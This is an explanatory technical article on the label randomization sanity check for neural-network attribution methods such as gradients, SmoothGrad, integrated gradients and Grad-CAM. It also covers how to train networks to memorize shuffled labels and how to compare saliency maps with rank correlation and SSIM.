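# The label randomization test for attribution methods

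## What the test compares and where it came from

The label randomization test checks attribution methods, which score how important each part of an input is to a neural network's output. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed the test and illustrated it with CT scans. In this example, a network learns to predict diagnoses from scans, and an attribution method highlights the parts of each scan that mattered for the prediction. A new network is then trained on the same scans with the diagnoses assigned at random, and the method is applied to the scans again. If the highlighted parts have not changed, the method explained nothing about how a scan relates to its correct diagnosis, because the second network had no such relation to learn.

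Researchers need a check of this kind because nobody knows the right map in advance. A prediction is one number and an image has thousands of pixels, so there are infinitely many ways to divide the number among the pixels, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*. When a map looks odd, either the network or the method may be at fault. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) reported in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that they could not think of an empirical evaluation that separated the two. The methods also disagree with one another. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A correlation of 1 means that two explanations put the features in the same order,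 and 0 means that their orders are unrelated.

Looking at the maps doesn't help much either. An edge detector is an image filter that marks sharp changes in brightness, using no network or training data. Yet Adebayo and colleagues found its output strikingly similar to the maps of some attribution methods. On the CT scans, its output would be the same before and after the labels are shuffled. The test works without a known correct map because it checks only whether the map changes once the relation it is supposed to explain is gone.

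### Scores and maps

A classifier assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes. Given an input x, a neural network classifier computes a number S_c(x) for every class c, the class score, and picks the class with the highest one:

class(x) = argmax over c of S_c(x)

A final step, the softmax, usually turns the scores into probabilities by dividing each exp(S_c) by the sum of the exponentials for all classes. Attribution methods often use the scores from before that step. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) preferred the raw score when they searched for images that a network would place firmly in a given class, because a class's probability can rise when only the other classes' scores fall.

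An attribution method takes a network and an input with d parts, x₁ to x_d, and returns a score for each part. For an image, the parts are pixels or the separate colour values of each pixel. A saliency map displays these scores as an image. A negative score means that the pixel counts against the class. A signed map shows positive and negative scores in different colours, commonly red and blue (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017, *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*). An absolute map drops the signs. Simonyan and colleagues made absolute maps, giving each pixel the largest absolute score among its three colour values.

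### Seven attribution methods

Write S for the score of the class under study and ∂S/∂xᵢ for the rate at which it changes when pixel i changes. The simplest method, the gradient, uses this rate as it stands:

Eᵢ = ∂S/∂xᵢ

Gradient saliency scores each pixel by how much a tiny change in that pixel would change the class score. One backward pass through the network computes the scores for all pixels.

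Gradient maps tend to look noisy, and Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, traced part of the noise to gradients that fluctuate sharply between images no human could tell apart. Their remedy was an average:

Eᵢ = (1/N) Σₙ ∂S(x + gₙ)/∂xᵢ, where each gₙ is random noise from a normal distribution

SmoothGrad makes N noisy copies of the image, computes the gradient for each, and averages the results. On the network tested, noise of 10 to 20% of the range of pixel values worked well, and using more than 50 copies changed the result little. The same averaging can be applied to any gradient-based method.

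Gradient times input multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's own value:

Eᵢ = xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ

The product estimates how much the score would drop if the pixel were set to zero. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) interprets the method this way and recommends it as a substantial improvement on plain gradient maps.

Both the gradient and its product with the input can miss a feature that plainly matters. Sundararajan and colleagues give a small example built from a rectified linear unit (ReLU), the standard component that passes positive numbers on and turns negative ones into zero. The function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit, although the output would be 0 instead of 1 had x been 0. Their own method, integrated gradients, measures the input against a baseline x′ that stands for the absence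 of any signal, for images usually a black one:

Eᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt

Integrated gradients averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the image, then multiplies that average by the change in the pixel's value. In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the average is ½. Since x changes by 2, its score is 1, which equals the whole change in the output.

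Gradient times input and integrated gradients are both input-multiplied methods, meaning that their scores contain the input value as a factor, or the difference from the baseline if the baseline is not zero. ε-LRP and DeepLIFT also belong to this family, although they pass relevance backwards through the network layer by layer. Ancona and colleagues proved that, in networks whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs, ε-LRP equals gradient times input, and so does DeepLIFT if the baseline is zero and the layers have no additive biases.

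Guided backpropagation, from Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, changes the backward pass itself. Let fˡ be the activation at a ReLU in layer l, and Rˡ⁺¹ the signal that arrives there from the layer above on the way back. The signal that continues downwards is

Rˡ = 1[fˡ > 0] · 1[Rˡ⁺¹ > 0] · Rˡ⁺¹

where each bracket is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The method computes a gradient but discards, at every ReLU, whatever is negative on the way back or belongs to a unit that was inactive on the way forward. An ordinary gradient applies only the condition on fˡ. With the other condition added, the result is no longer the gradient of any score, and Springenberg and colleagues call it an imputed version of one.

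Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) uses the last convolutional layer of an image classifier, near the network's output. This layer produces a stack of small grids A¹, A², and so on, called feature maps. Each feature map records where in the image some learned pattern occurs.

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ and L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

Here Z is the number of positions in a grid. Grad-CAM weights each feature map by its average effect on the class score, adds them up and keeps the positive part. The result shows regions and no detail: for two widely used networks of the time the grid had 14 by 14 cells. Guided Grad-CAM enlarges the grid to the size of the image and multiplies it, pixel by pixel, with the guided backpropagation map G:

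Eᵢ = Lᵢ · Gᵢ

It keeps the fine detail of guided backpropagation only in the regions that Grad-CAM marks.

### The linear model

A linear model is small enough to work out by hand what these methods return. Take f(x) = w·x = w₁x₁ + … + w_dx_d and let f be the score. Its slope in the direction of xᵢ is wᵢ, at every point. The gradient is therefore w for every input, and SmoothGrad, which averages N copies of w, returns w as well. Gradient times input gives wᵢxᵢ. Integrated gradients from a zero baseline gives the same:

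xᵢ · ∫₀¹ wᵢ dt = wᵢxᵢ

Both input-multiplied methods return the elementwise product of w and x. Guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM do not apply because the model has no ReLUs or convolutional layers.

Adebayo and colleagues mistakenly print half this value for integrated gradients, w/2 times the input. Integrated-gradients scores must sum to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. For a linear model with a zero baseline, that difference is f(x). Let w = (3, −2) and x = (2, 1), so that f(x) = 6 − 2 = 4. The scores wᵢxᵢ are 6 and −2, which sum to 4, but the halved scores, 3 and −1, sum to 2. The printed derivation has wα under the integral instead of w, and α integrates to ½. The extra factor probably came from differentiating with respect to the endpoint of the path instead of taking the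 slope of the network at each point along it. The mistake does not affect the paper's argument, because halving every score changes neither the order of the pixels nor the look of a rescaled map.

The attributions w and w times x can rank the same features differently. Ancona and colleagues illustrate this with a model that predicts capital in ten years as 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another. By the gradient, the second investment matters more, since an extra dollar there adds about ten times as much to the final capital. But suppose the investor put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second. Gradient times input then gives 105,000 and 10,000, so the first matters far more, because it produces most of the final $115,000. (The paper misprints the 10,000 as 1,000, but its total is right.) Ancona and colleagues call the gradient a local attribution and the product a global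 one. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) uses the two terms the other way round, so they are best avoided.

Multiplying the gradient by the input affects the result of the label randomization test. Suppose that training a linear model on the true labels produces weights w, and training it on shuffled labels produces unrelated weights v. The two gradient maps are then w and v. The two input-multiplied maps have entries wᵢxᵢ and vᵢxᵢ, which share the factor xᵢ, so both maps are zero wherever a pixel is zero, whatever either model learned. Smilkov and colleagues had already warned that if zero encodes black, an input-multiplied map for a black ball on a white background can never highlight the ball. Adebayo and colleagues make a similar point about a linear model with random weights, whose gradient map is white noise while its integrated-gradients map is a noisy copy of the input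 image. Part of any similarity between two input-multiplied maps therefore comes from the image and would be there for any pair of models.

### The test in five steps

Adebayo and colleagues mostly call their procedure the data randomization test, though they also use the name label randomization test. It runs as follows.

1. Permute the labels. Shuffle the labels of the training set among the inputs and leave the inputs alone. Every class keeps the number of examples it had.
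2. Retrain. Train a network of the same architecture on the shuffled set. This is the permuted-label network. The network trained on the original labels is the true-label network.
3. Confirm memorization. Nothing in the inputs now predicts the labels, so the network can fit them only case by case. Its accuracy should be high on the training set (Adebayo and colleagues required more than 95%) and no better than guessing on new inputs.
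4. Compute maps for the same inputs. Apply each attribution method to both networks on one common set of inputs.
5. Compare. Set the two maps for each input side by side, by eye and with a measure of similarity such as Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and expresses how far two maps put the pixels in the same order.

If a method's maps barely change between the two networks, the method does not depend on the relation between inputs and labels and cannot help with a task that depends on that relation. Adebayo and colleagues describe this in terms of invariances, which are changes to the model or the data that do not affect a method's output. Every method has some invariances, and whether one of them disqualifies the method depends on the task. For example, an edge detector ignores labels, but that does not matter when the task is to find edges.

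A method passes the test if its maps change. Sarpong and Commey treat passing as necessary but not sufficient for calling a method's output an explanation, since a method can pass and still be useless for the task at hand.

### From statistics to saliency maps

The idea of shuffling labels comes from randomization tests in statistics. To test whether a drug works, for example, a researcher computes the difference in outcomes between treated and untreated patients, then repeatedly reassigns the labels "treated" and "untreated" at random and recomputes the difference. If the drug does nothing, the labels are arbitrary, and the real difference should look like one of the shuffled ones. Statisticians call the test non-parametric because it doesn't assume how the measurements are distributed.

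Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) applied the idea to neural networks in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* and described their experiments as a variant of this test. They trained standard image classifiers on random labels and found that the networks fitted these labels easily. Generalization, a network's ability to do well on inputs outside its training set, was usually attributed to the choice of model or to methods that keep a network from fitting noise. Zhang and colleagues concluded that these explanations could not distinguish a network that generalizes from one that does not.

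Adebayo and colleagues name this work as the inspiration for their test and add that they use it for an entirely different purpose. (Moritz Hardt is an author of both papers.) Zhang and colleagues had found that a network could fit random labels. Adebayo and colleagues used this to get a second network, with the same architecture and training inputs, that had learned no general rule connecting inputs with labels. The test would hardly be practical if networks could not memorize shuffled labels. Training would stall at step 3, and any difference between the maps might only reflect the fact that one network had fitted its data and the other had not.

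A statistician running a permutation test shuffles the labels many times, and the spread of the results shows how large a difference chance alone can produce. Adebayo and colleagues describe only one permuted-label network for each combination of architecture and dataset, so their comparison gives a degree of similarity but no significance level, and readers have to judge how similar is too similar. The shuffling in the drug trial also tests whether the labels matter, whereas here it tests the attribution method. In image classification the true labels certainly matter, since a network trained on them predicts new cases well, so if shuffling them makes no difference to the maps, the attribution method is at fault.

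The same 2018 paper contains a companion, the weight randomization test. It replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, either cumulatively from the output layer down or one layer at a time, and compares the attribution maps from before and after, without retraining the network. A network whose weights have all been replaced retains nothing from training, whereas one trained on permuted labels has memorized its training set.

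The weight test came first. *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), a workshop paper later absorbed into the longer study, compared maps from trained and randomly initialized networks and found them similar. A response, *A Note about* (2018), applied integrated gradients to images of handwritten digits as the network's learned weights were randomized layer by layer. Under each map it printed the sum of the raw scores, which approximates the difference in class score between the digit and a black image. This is the completeness property, and it holds for random weights as well as trained ones, so a method can satisfy it exactly and still need both randomization tests.

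## Training a network to memorize permuted labels

Training settings that work well on true labels can fail on permuted ones. If the network learns nothing from the permuted labels, almost any attribution method will pass the test. A sound method may fail if some examples keep their true labels after shuffling, because the two networks' attribution maps may then stay similar.

### Why memorization is possible

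Zhang and colleagues trained networks on random labels for CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten equally common classes. They switched off regularization, the techniques that discourage a network from fitting noise, and otherwise kept the settings they had used for true labels. Small versions of the convolutional networks Inception and AlexNet memorized the labels, as did two fully connected networks, although Zhang and colleagues had expected training to stall or at least slow down sharply.

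| Network | Weights | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1.65 million | 100% | 9.78% | 85.75% |
| Inception without batch normalization | 1.65 million | 100% | 10.12% | 82.00% |
| AlexNet | 1.39 million | 99.82% | 9.86% | 76.07% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1.74 million | 100% | 10.48% | 52.39% |
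| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1.21 million | 99.34% | 10.61% | 50.51% |

Guessing gives 10% accuracy on the test images. With random labels, the loss (the quantity that training reduces) took longer to start falling but then fell quickly. The larger trial used ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. On random labels, the full-size Inception v3 reached 95.20% training accuracy and 0.11% test accuracy, where guessing gives 0.1%. Zhang and colleagues had not tuned anything for this run and thought perfect training accuracy was probably achievable.

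They also proved that a ReLU network with a single hidden layer and 2n + d weights can assign any values whatever to n different inputs with d parts each. The proof picks a direction a in which every input has a different position zᵢ = a·xᵢ, and numbers the inputs in that order. It then puts one threshold just before each input, so that b₁ < z₁ < b₂ < z₂ and so on, and uses the network

c(x) = Σⱼ wⱼ · max(a·x − bⱼ, 0)

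The first input activates only the first unit, so w₁ alone determines its output. The second input activates two units, but w₁ is already fixed, so some value of w₂ gives the right output. The same step works for every later input. For CIFAR-10, with images cropped to 28 by 28 pixels and three colour values per pixel, 2n + d is 102,352. Every network in the table has more than ten times that many weights.

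The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but training still has to find them. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, use the term effective capacity for what a given network can learn with a given training procedure. A network can be too narrow to have the effective capacity to memorize its training set. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained convolutional networks of eight widths on CIFAR-10 images with random labels, for up to 100 passes through the training set. The width needed for memorization grew roughly as the 0.4 power of the number of images, so a training set 16 times as large needs a network about three times as wide.

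### Choosing the labels

Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the existing labels. Zhang and colleagues, and later Attri and Guth, drew a new label for each image, with every class equally likely. The choice hardly matters when the classes are equally common. On CIFAR-10, redrawing typically changes the size of a class by about 67 images out of 5,000, and both procedures leave about 10% of the images with their original label by chance. When the classes are unequal, a uniform draw makes rare classes common. The second network then differs from the first in how often each class appeared in its training data, and the maps might reflect that. Shuffling avoids this problem because it keeps the class sizes.

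Images that receive their true label by chance should keep it. If the labels are reshuffled until every one is wrong, the network can learn that the label is never the true class. With two classes, this would ruin the test, because changing every label only swaps the names of the classes.

The randomization should also cover the whole training set. Zhang and colleagues tried partial randomization, in which each image receives a random class with probability p and otherwise keeps its label. With C classes, the share of correct labels is then

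1 − p + p/C

which is 55% for ten classes and p = 0.5. Their networks fitted the training set perfectly at every value of p. Test error rose steadily with p and approached the 90% of pure guessing only as p approached 1. A network trained on half-random labels can therefore have perfect training accuracy and still have learned a good deal about the true classes.

Once shuffled, the labels must stay the same throughout training, because a network memorizes an image by meeting it repeatedly with the same label. Suppose that every epoch brings a new shuffle. An image then carries label c in a share p_c of the epochs, where p_c is the frequency of class c, and its average loss is

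−Σ_c p_c log q_c(x)

where q_c(x) is the probability that the network assigns to class c. This sum is smallest when q_c(x) = p_c, whatever the image. The best available strategy is to ignore the input and output the class frequencies. If the output is constant, every gradient is zero and there are no maps to compare.

Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, added a second output layer to an ImageNet classifier and trained it to predict random labels from the classifier's internal features. The layer's accuracy rose to about 70% when the labels were fixed, but stayed at chance in a control where they were reshuffled every epoch.

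It is easy to randomize the labels again in every epoch by mistake. This happens if the loading function picks a random label each time it fetches an image. It is safer to shuffle the labels once, save the result and count how many match the originals before training starts. For 50,000 images in ten equal classes, the count should be within about 200 of 5,000.

### Regularization and augmentation

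Weight decay, a common regularizer, pulls all weights towards zero during training. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, AlexNet with its default weight decay failed to converge on random CIFAR-10 labels, although the same setting slightly improved its test accuracy on true labels. With weight decay, Inception and the larger fully connected network still reached 100% training accuracy on random labels, and the smaller fully connected network reached 99.21%.

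On ImageNet with random labels, Inception v3 reached a training accuracy of 95.20% without regularization, 87.81% with weight decay, and 91.18% with both weight decay and dropout, which switches off random units during training. It is odd that adding dropout raised accuracy, but the runs were untuned, so the difference may mean little. Only the run without regularization would have met the 95% criterion of Adebayo and colleagues, by 0.2 percentage points.

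A regularizer that works well on true labels may still prevent a network from memorizing permuted ones. Arpit and colleagues found that well-tuned regularization, such as dropout, can limit the fitting of noise without harming performance on real data. Becker and colleagues found that dropout, weight decay and label smoothing each lowered accuracy on random labels. (Label smoothing trains the network towards slightly less than full confidence in the given label.) Adebayo and colleagues used a small weight decay on their convolutional network. If they kept it for the permuted labels, it was weak enough for the network to memorize the labels of their simple images, which were handwritten digits and items of clothing.

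Data augmentation slows memorization. In every epoch, it replaces each image with a randomly altered copy, such as a cropped or rotated one, that keeps the same label. Zhang and colleagues trained the small Inception to 99.93% accuracy on random labels with random cropping, and to 99.28% with flips and rotations of up to 25 degrees. Both results took more epochs and a change to one setting. The paper calls this setting the "weight decay factor", but the value given, 0.95, is the factor by which the learning rate shrank after each epoch, so they probably made the learning rate shrink more slowly.

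Stronger augmentation slows memorization far more. In *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization*, Anagnostidis, Bachmann and colleagues (2022) trained a ResNet-18 on random CIFAR-10 labels, using a combination of crops, flips, colour changes and blends of two images. The network made no progress for about 3,000 epochs and then suddenly began to fit the labels. The researchers attribute the delay to the network's limited capacity. In a separate experiment, they made a fixed number of altered copies of each image and gave every copy its own random label. As the number of copies grew, the network could no longer fit them all in 980,000 updates. Augmentation during training supplies practically unlimited copies, so the network cannot store them one by one and has to learn what the copies of an image have in common. This also gives it features that are useful for the true classes.

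The simplest policy is to switch off regularization and augmentation for both networks. Switching them off only for the permuted-label network would add a second difference between the two, and the maps might reflect that difference instead of the labels. However, switching them off for both weakens the true-label network. For Inception on CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues report 89.05% test accuracy with cropping and weight decay and 85.75% with neither. On ImageNet, removing all regularization and augmentation cut test accuracy from 77.84% to 59.80%. The test would then use maps from a weaker model than the one deployed, and to apply the result to the deployed model, we must assume that the attribution method behaves the same way on both. Light weight decay in both networks is a reasonable compromise if the permuted-label network still memorizes its labels.

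### When to stop

The criterion of 95% training accuracy leaves up to 2,500 of 50,000 labels unlearned. If the attribution maps are for training images, the test should exclude the images whose labels the network has not memorized, or training should continue. Attri and Guth used a stricter criterion and ended individual runs at 100% training accuracy or after 100 epochs.

Training accuracy should be measured in a separate pass over the whole training set, with dropout and augmentation off, because the running average that training software displays mixes results from different stages of an epoch. Early stopping must also be off if it depends on validation data, because accuracy on held-out examples does not improve with permuted labels and training would end before the network memorized them.

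The permuted-label network takes longer to reach 95% training accuracy, so if both networks stop there, their training times differ. If both train for the same time instead, the true-label network continues for many epochs after it has fitted its data. Comparing the true-label network's maps when it reaches 95% with its maps at the end of the longer run shows whether the extra training changes them.

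### Unequal classes

With classes of very different sizes, 95% training accuracy proves little. Suppose that 90% of a set of CT scans are healthy and 10% show a disease. After shuffling, a scan of class c keeps its label with probability p_c, the share of that class in the pool. Such scans also make up a share p_c of the data, so the expected share of unchanged labels is

Σ_c p_c²

With ten equal classes, shuffling leaves an average of 10 × 0.1² = 10% of the labels unchanged. With the CT scans, 90% of which are healthy, it leaves 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% unchanged. The label "disease" is still equally likely on a healthy scan and a diseased one after shuffling. But a network that ignores the scans and always predicts "healthy" already has 90% training accuracy. To reach 95%, it needs to memorize only half of the scans labelled "disease", or 5% of the training set.

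The remedy is to compute training accuracy separately for each assigned label and require 95% for every one. In the example, the network would score 100% on scans labelled "healthy" but only 50% on those labelled "disease". Another check measures accuracy only on the 18% of scans whose labels changed, half from healthy to diseased and half the other way. On these scans, a network that always answers "healthy" scores 50%, one that gives the true diagnosis scores 0%, and one that has memorized the labels scores nearly 100%.

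Test accuracy can mislead in the same way. If a tenth of new scans are diseased, a network that labels a random tenth of them diseased will be right 82% of the time, and one that labels them all healthy will be right 90% of the time, though neither has learned anything about the disease. Averaging the accuracy on healthy scans with the accuracy on diseased scans gives 50% in both cases, so 50% is the chance level. Researchers with enough data can avoid the problem by selecting the same number of examples from each class before shuffling the labels, then training both networks on that selection.

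### Training time and the number of permutations

Attri and Guth measured how long memorization takes. They trained a network with three convolutional layers and one fully connected hidden layer on between 3,125 and 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, without augmentation and with 108 images per update. The number of epochs to 95% training accuracy followed

t₉₅(n) = a + b/n

where n is the number of training images. The constant a, the number of epochs that would remain for an unlimited training set, was about 10.3 for true labels and 34.7 for random ones. The constant b was nearly the same for both, about 75,000. For all 50,000 images, b/n is 1.5, and for 3,125 images it is 24.

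| Training images | Epochs, true labels | Epochs, random labels | Updates, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,125 | 34.3 | 58.7 | about 1,700 |
| 50,000 | 11.8 | 36.2 | about 16,800 |

On the full training set, the network takes about three times as many epochs to fit random labels as true ones. The smallest set requires more epochs than the full set, but each epoch has only 29 updates instead of 463, so the total number of updates is about a tenth as large.

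The curve summarizes single runs at five sizes, and Attri and Guth do not present it as a general law. Arpit and colleagues had found the opposite trend, with more epochs needed as the training set grew, especially when they replaced images with noise. They used fully connected networks and counted epochs to 100% accuracy. The type of network may explain the disagreement, but neither group tested this. A trial run on the network in question is a better guide for planning a label randomization test than either result.

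Training on images of this size takes little time in absolute terms. On one A100 GPU, Attri and Guth trained 20 networks on the full CIFAR-10 training set in 52.2 minutes with true labels and 90.8 minutes with random labels, or 2.6 and 4.5 minutes per network. Their stopping rule was much stricter than 95%.

Training takes so little compute that there is little reason to use only one permutation. Each additional network should have a new shuffle and new random starting weights, because the maps may depend on both. The starting weights alone make a difference. Attri and Guth trained 20 networks on the same random labels, and the networks still disagreed in their predictions for new images.

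A permutation test needs at least 19 permuted-label networks to reach a one-sided significance level of 5%, because a true-label network then has one chance in 20 of ranking first on the chosen measure by luck. At Attri and Guth's speeds, training 19 permuted-label networks and 20 true-label networks with different starting weights would take about 2.3 hours. ImageNet requires more computation, and Zhang and colleagues spread their training over 50 parallel workers. Using a subset of the images makes several permutations practical there.

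### Signs of failed memorization

Most failures are visible in the training and test accuracy before anyone computes an attribution map. The loss also helps detect them. For C classes of equal size, a network that assigns the same probability to every class has a cross-entropy loss of ln C, which is 2.30 for ten classes.

| Observation | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Loss stays near ln C | Labels change between epochs, weight decay is too strong, or fitting has not begun | Compare the labels used in two epochs, remove weight decay, then train longer |
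| Training accuracy levels off below the threshold | The network is too narrow, or regularization or augmentation is on | Widen both networks or simplify the training settings |
| Training accuracy stays at the share of the largest class | The network always predicts that class | Check accuracy for each label and balance the classes |
| Permuted labels take no longer to fit than true ones | The shuffle did not take effect | Count the labels that match the originals |
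| Test accuracy is above chance | True labels have leaked into the training set | Count the matches and inspect the shuffling code |
| Test accuracy is below chance | The procedure forced labels to differ from the true class | Shuffle again and keep coincidental matches |

Test accuracy varies a little by chance. For 10,000 test images in ten equal classes, the standard error is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 10,000), or 0.3 percentage points. The results of Zhang and colleagues on CIFAR-10, between 9.78% and 10.61%, all lie within about two standard errors of 10%. The real spread may be somewhat wider, because a network tends to classify similar images alike, so its errors are not independent. A test accuracy of 15% would still be far outside that range.

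True labels usually leak through because of errors in the code. A program may shuffle images and labels together, which changes their order but keeps every pair intact. If the file lists the examples class by class, a program that shuffles only within small blocks will mostly exchange labels between images of the same class. Counting the images that still have their original label reveals both errors.

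Both the permuted-label network and the true-label network should start from random weights. If the permuted-label network starts from weights pretrained on true labels, it may memorize the shuffled labels and score at chance on new images while still retaining features from the earlier training. Neither result would reveal the retained features.

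## Computing and comparing the two sets of maps

The researcher applies the attribution method to both trained networks, using the same images, and compares the resulting maps. The result depends on the images, the class score the method explains and the similarity measure. It also depends on how much the maps vary between networks trained on the same labels, which the researcher can measure only by training more networks.

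### Training images or test images

Suppose a training image shows a 3 and the shuffle has given it the label 7. The true-label network outputs 3, and the permuted-label network outputs 7, which it has memorized. For a new image of a 3, the true-label network still outputs 3. The permuted-label network never saw a label for this image, so its answer is arbitrary, and another memorizing network might give a different one. The test therefore compares a learned answer with a memorized one on training images, but with an arbitrary one on test images.

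Adebayo and colleagues used test images, as did *Visual Explanations via Iterated Integrated Attributions* (2023), which applied the label randomization test to a new attribution method. Test images are the natural choice because people mostly want explanations for new inputs. Training images have the advantage that both networks were trained to give a definite answer for them. Since the networks already exist, making maps for both kinds of image takes little extra computation.

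About a tenth of the training images keep their original label by chance. In MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, that is about 6,000 of the 60,000 images. Both networks output the same class on these images, one because it learned the class and the other because it memorized the label, so a difference in the predicted class cannot explain any difference between their maps. In *SAM*, Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) similarly compared four ImageNet classifiers using only the 1,735 sampled images that all four classified correctly.

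The choice of images also affects the comparison. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a digit is the only thing in an MNIST image, so maps from very different networks may all reasonably highlight it. They therefore joined pairs of ImageNet pictures, such as an espresso and a baboon, and let only one determine the label. The maps of a network trained on this task highlighted the picture that determined the label, while those of an untrained network highlighted both. They were studying the weight randomization test, but a label randomization test could use the same kind of image.

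### The class score

An attribution method explains one class score at a time, and the two networks usually assign different classes to the same image. The researcher can choose the class in three ways.

| Class explained | In the true-label network | In the permuted-label network |
|---|---|---|
| True class | Usually its own answer | For about 90% of images, a class it did not choose |
| Each network's own prediction | Usually the true class | The memorized class on training images, an arbitrary class on test images |
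| Memorized class (training images only) | For about 90% of images, a class it did not choose | Its own answer |

Adebayo and colleagues describe the score as the logit, or raw class score, "for a particular class", but do not specify in the paper which class they used. Anyone repeating the experiment should check the code linked from the paper, because the choice of class can change the result.

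There are good reasons to explain each network's own prediction. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) does this because a map should show how a model reached its decision, right or wrong, and because explaining the true label makes the model's accuracy a confounding factor. This problem is especially serious for a permuted-label network, because its accuracy is at chance.

However, if each map explains its own network's prediction, the maps may differ because the predicted classes differ, and not only because the networks learned different things. For example, one map might explain why a network answered 3 and the other why a second network answered 7. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, measured the effect of the class alone by comparing the same network's maps for the true class and a random class. On a scale where 1 means identical maps, some methods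 scored close to 1 and others between 0.4 and 0.8. A method from the second group could appear to pass the label randomization test even if shuffling the labels had changed only the predicted class.

For methods in the first group, the choice of class matters less. One variant of layer-wise relevance propagation gave almost the same map of a photograph for "Persian cat" as for "King Charles spaniel". Grad-CAM, one of the class activation methods, can behave similarly. In *CASE*, Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) compared the top 5% of pixels in the maps for a network's two most likely classes and found that most of the class activation methods they tested did not distinguish between the two classes.

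Explaining the true class in both networks keeps the class the same, at least in name. *A Note about* did this when it randomized weights, using the original image's label for every map. This works less well for permuted labels. The output for "3" in the permuted-label network was trained on a random tenth of the images, so it is unrelated to the digit 3. If a training image of a 3 received the label 7, training also lowered this output for that image, whereas it raised the same output in the true-label network. The permuted-label network's map may then look like the true-label network's map with its signs reversed.

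Sixt and colleagues saw such reversals when they randomized the last layer of a network. They computed the similarity twice, once with the original map and once with its signs flipped, and kept the higher value. *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* used the same rule. Keeping the higher value raises the average similarity even for unrelated maps, so researchers who use this rule should apply it to every comparison, including reference comparisons.

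A sensible default is to explain the true class in both networks and also report the result for each network's own predictions. The training images that kept their label by chance provide one check, because both policies nearly always explain the same class there. The true-label network provides another. If its maps for the true and memorized classes differ as much as the two networks' maps do, the change of class may account for the whole result under own predictions.

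### Settings of the attribution method

Some methods have their own settings, which must be the same for both networks. For instance, Bansal and colleagues found that SmoothGrad's maps were sensitive to the number of noisy copies and the amount of noise. They also found that LIME, which scores patches of an image by hiding random sets of them, gave different maps when only its random seed changed. Using the same noise or the same hidden patches for both networks removes this source of variation.

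Smoother methods also tend to produce similar maps for different networks. Bansal and colleagues compared an ordinary network with one trained to withstand small malicious changes to its input. The two networks' gradient maps had an average similarity of 0.239. When the researchers replaced the ordinary network's gradient map with its guided backpropagation map, the average rose to 0.377. A similarity of 0.4 may therefore be high for one method and low for another.

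### Rank correlation

Spearman's rank correlation replaces each score by its rank and then computes an ordinary (Pearson) correlation. If pixel i has rank rᵢ in one map and sᵢ in the other, then

ρ = Cov(r, s) / (σ_r · σ_s)

where Cov is the covariance and σ the standard deviation. Pixels with equal scores share the average of the ranks they occupy. Only the order matters, so rescaling a map has no effect.

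On a signed map, the ranks run from the most negative score to the most positive, while on an absolute map they run from the smallest magnitude to the largest. For example, the three-pixel maps (3, −2, 0) and (−3, 2, 0) have a signed ρ of −1 because their order is exactly reversed, but their absolute values are identical, so the absolute ρ is 1. The absolute version tests whether both networks give weight to the same pixels, and the signed version tests whether those pixels also count in the same direction.

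Whether a method passes can depend on whether the maps compared are absolute or signed. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, note that integrated gradients had failed the weight randomization test on absolute maps but passed it on signed ones. The two versions are the same for methods that return no negative scores, such as Grad-CAM.

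### Structural similarity

The structural similarity index, SSIM, was designed for comparing photographs. It slides a small window over both maps and computes, at each position,

SSIM = [(2μ_Aμ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁)] · [(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)]

Here μ_A and μ_B are the mean scores in the window, σ_A² and σ_B² the variances, and σ_AB the covariance. The small constants C₁ and C₂ keep the fractions stable when the other terms are close to zero. The similarity of the two maps is the average over all windows, which is 1 for identical maps. Adebayo and colleagues used windows five pixels wide.

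SSIM can overstate the similarity of two maps that share large areas of zeros. If both maps are zero throughout a window, only the constants in the formula remain and the window scores exactly 1. A digit on a black background has many such windows under any method that multiplies by the input. Adebayo and colleagues computed SSIM only for ImageNet because they considered the metric suited to natural images and wanted to avoid the somewhat artificial structure of MNIST and Fashion MNIST, a similar dataset of small clothing images.

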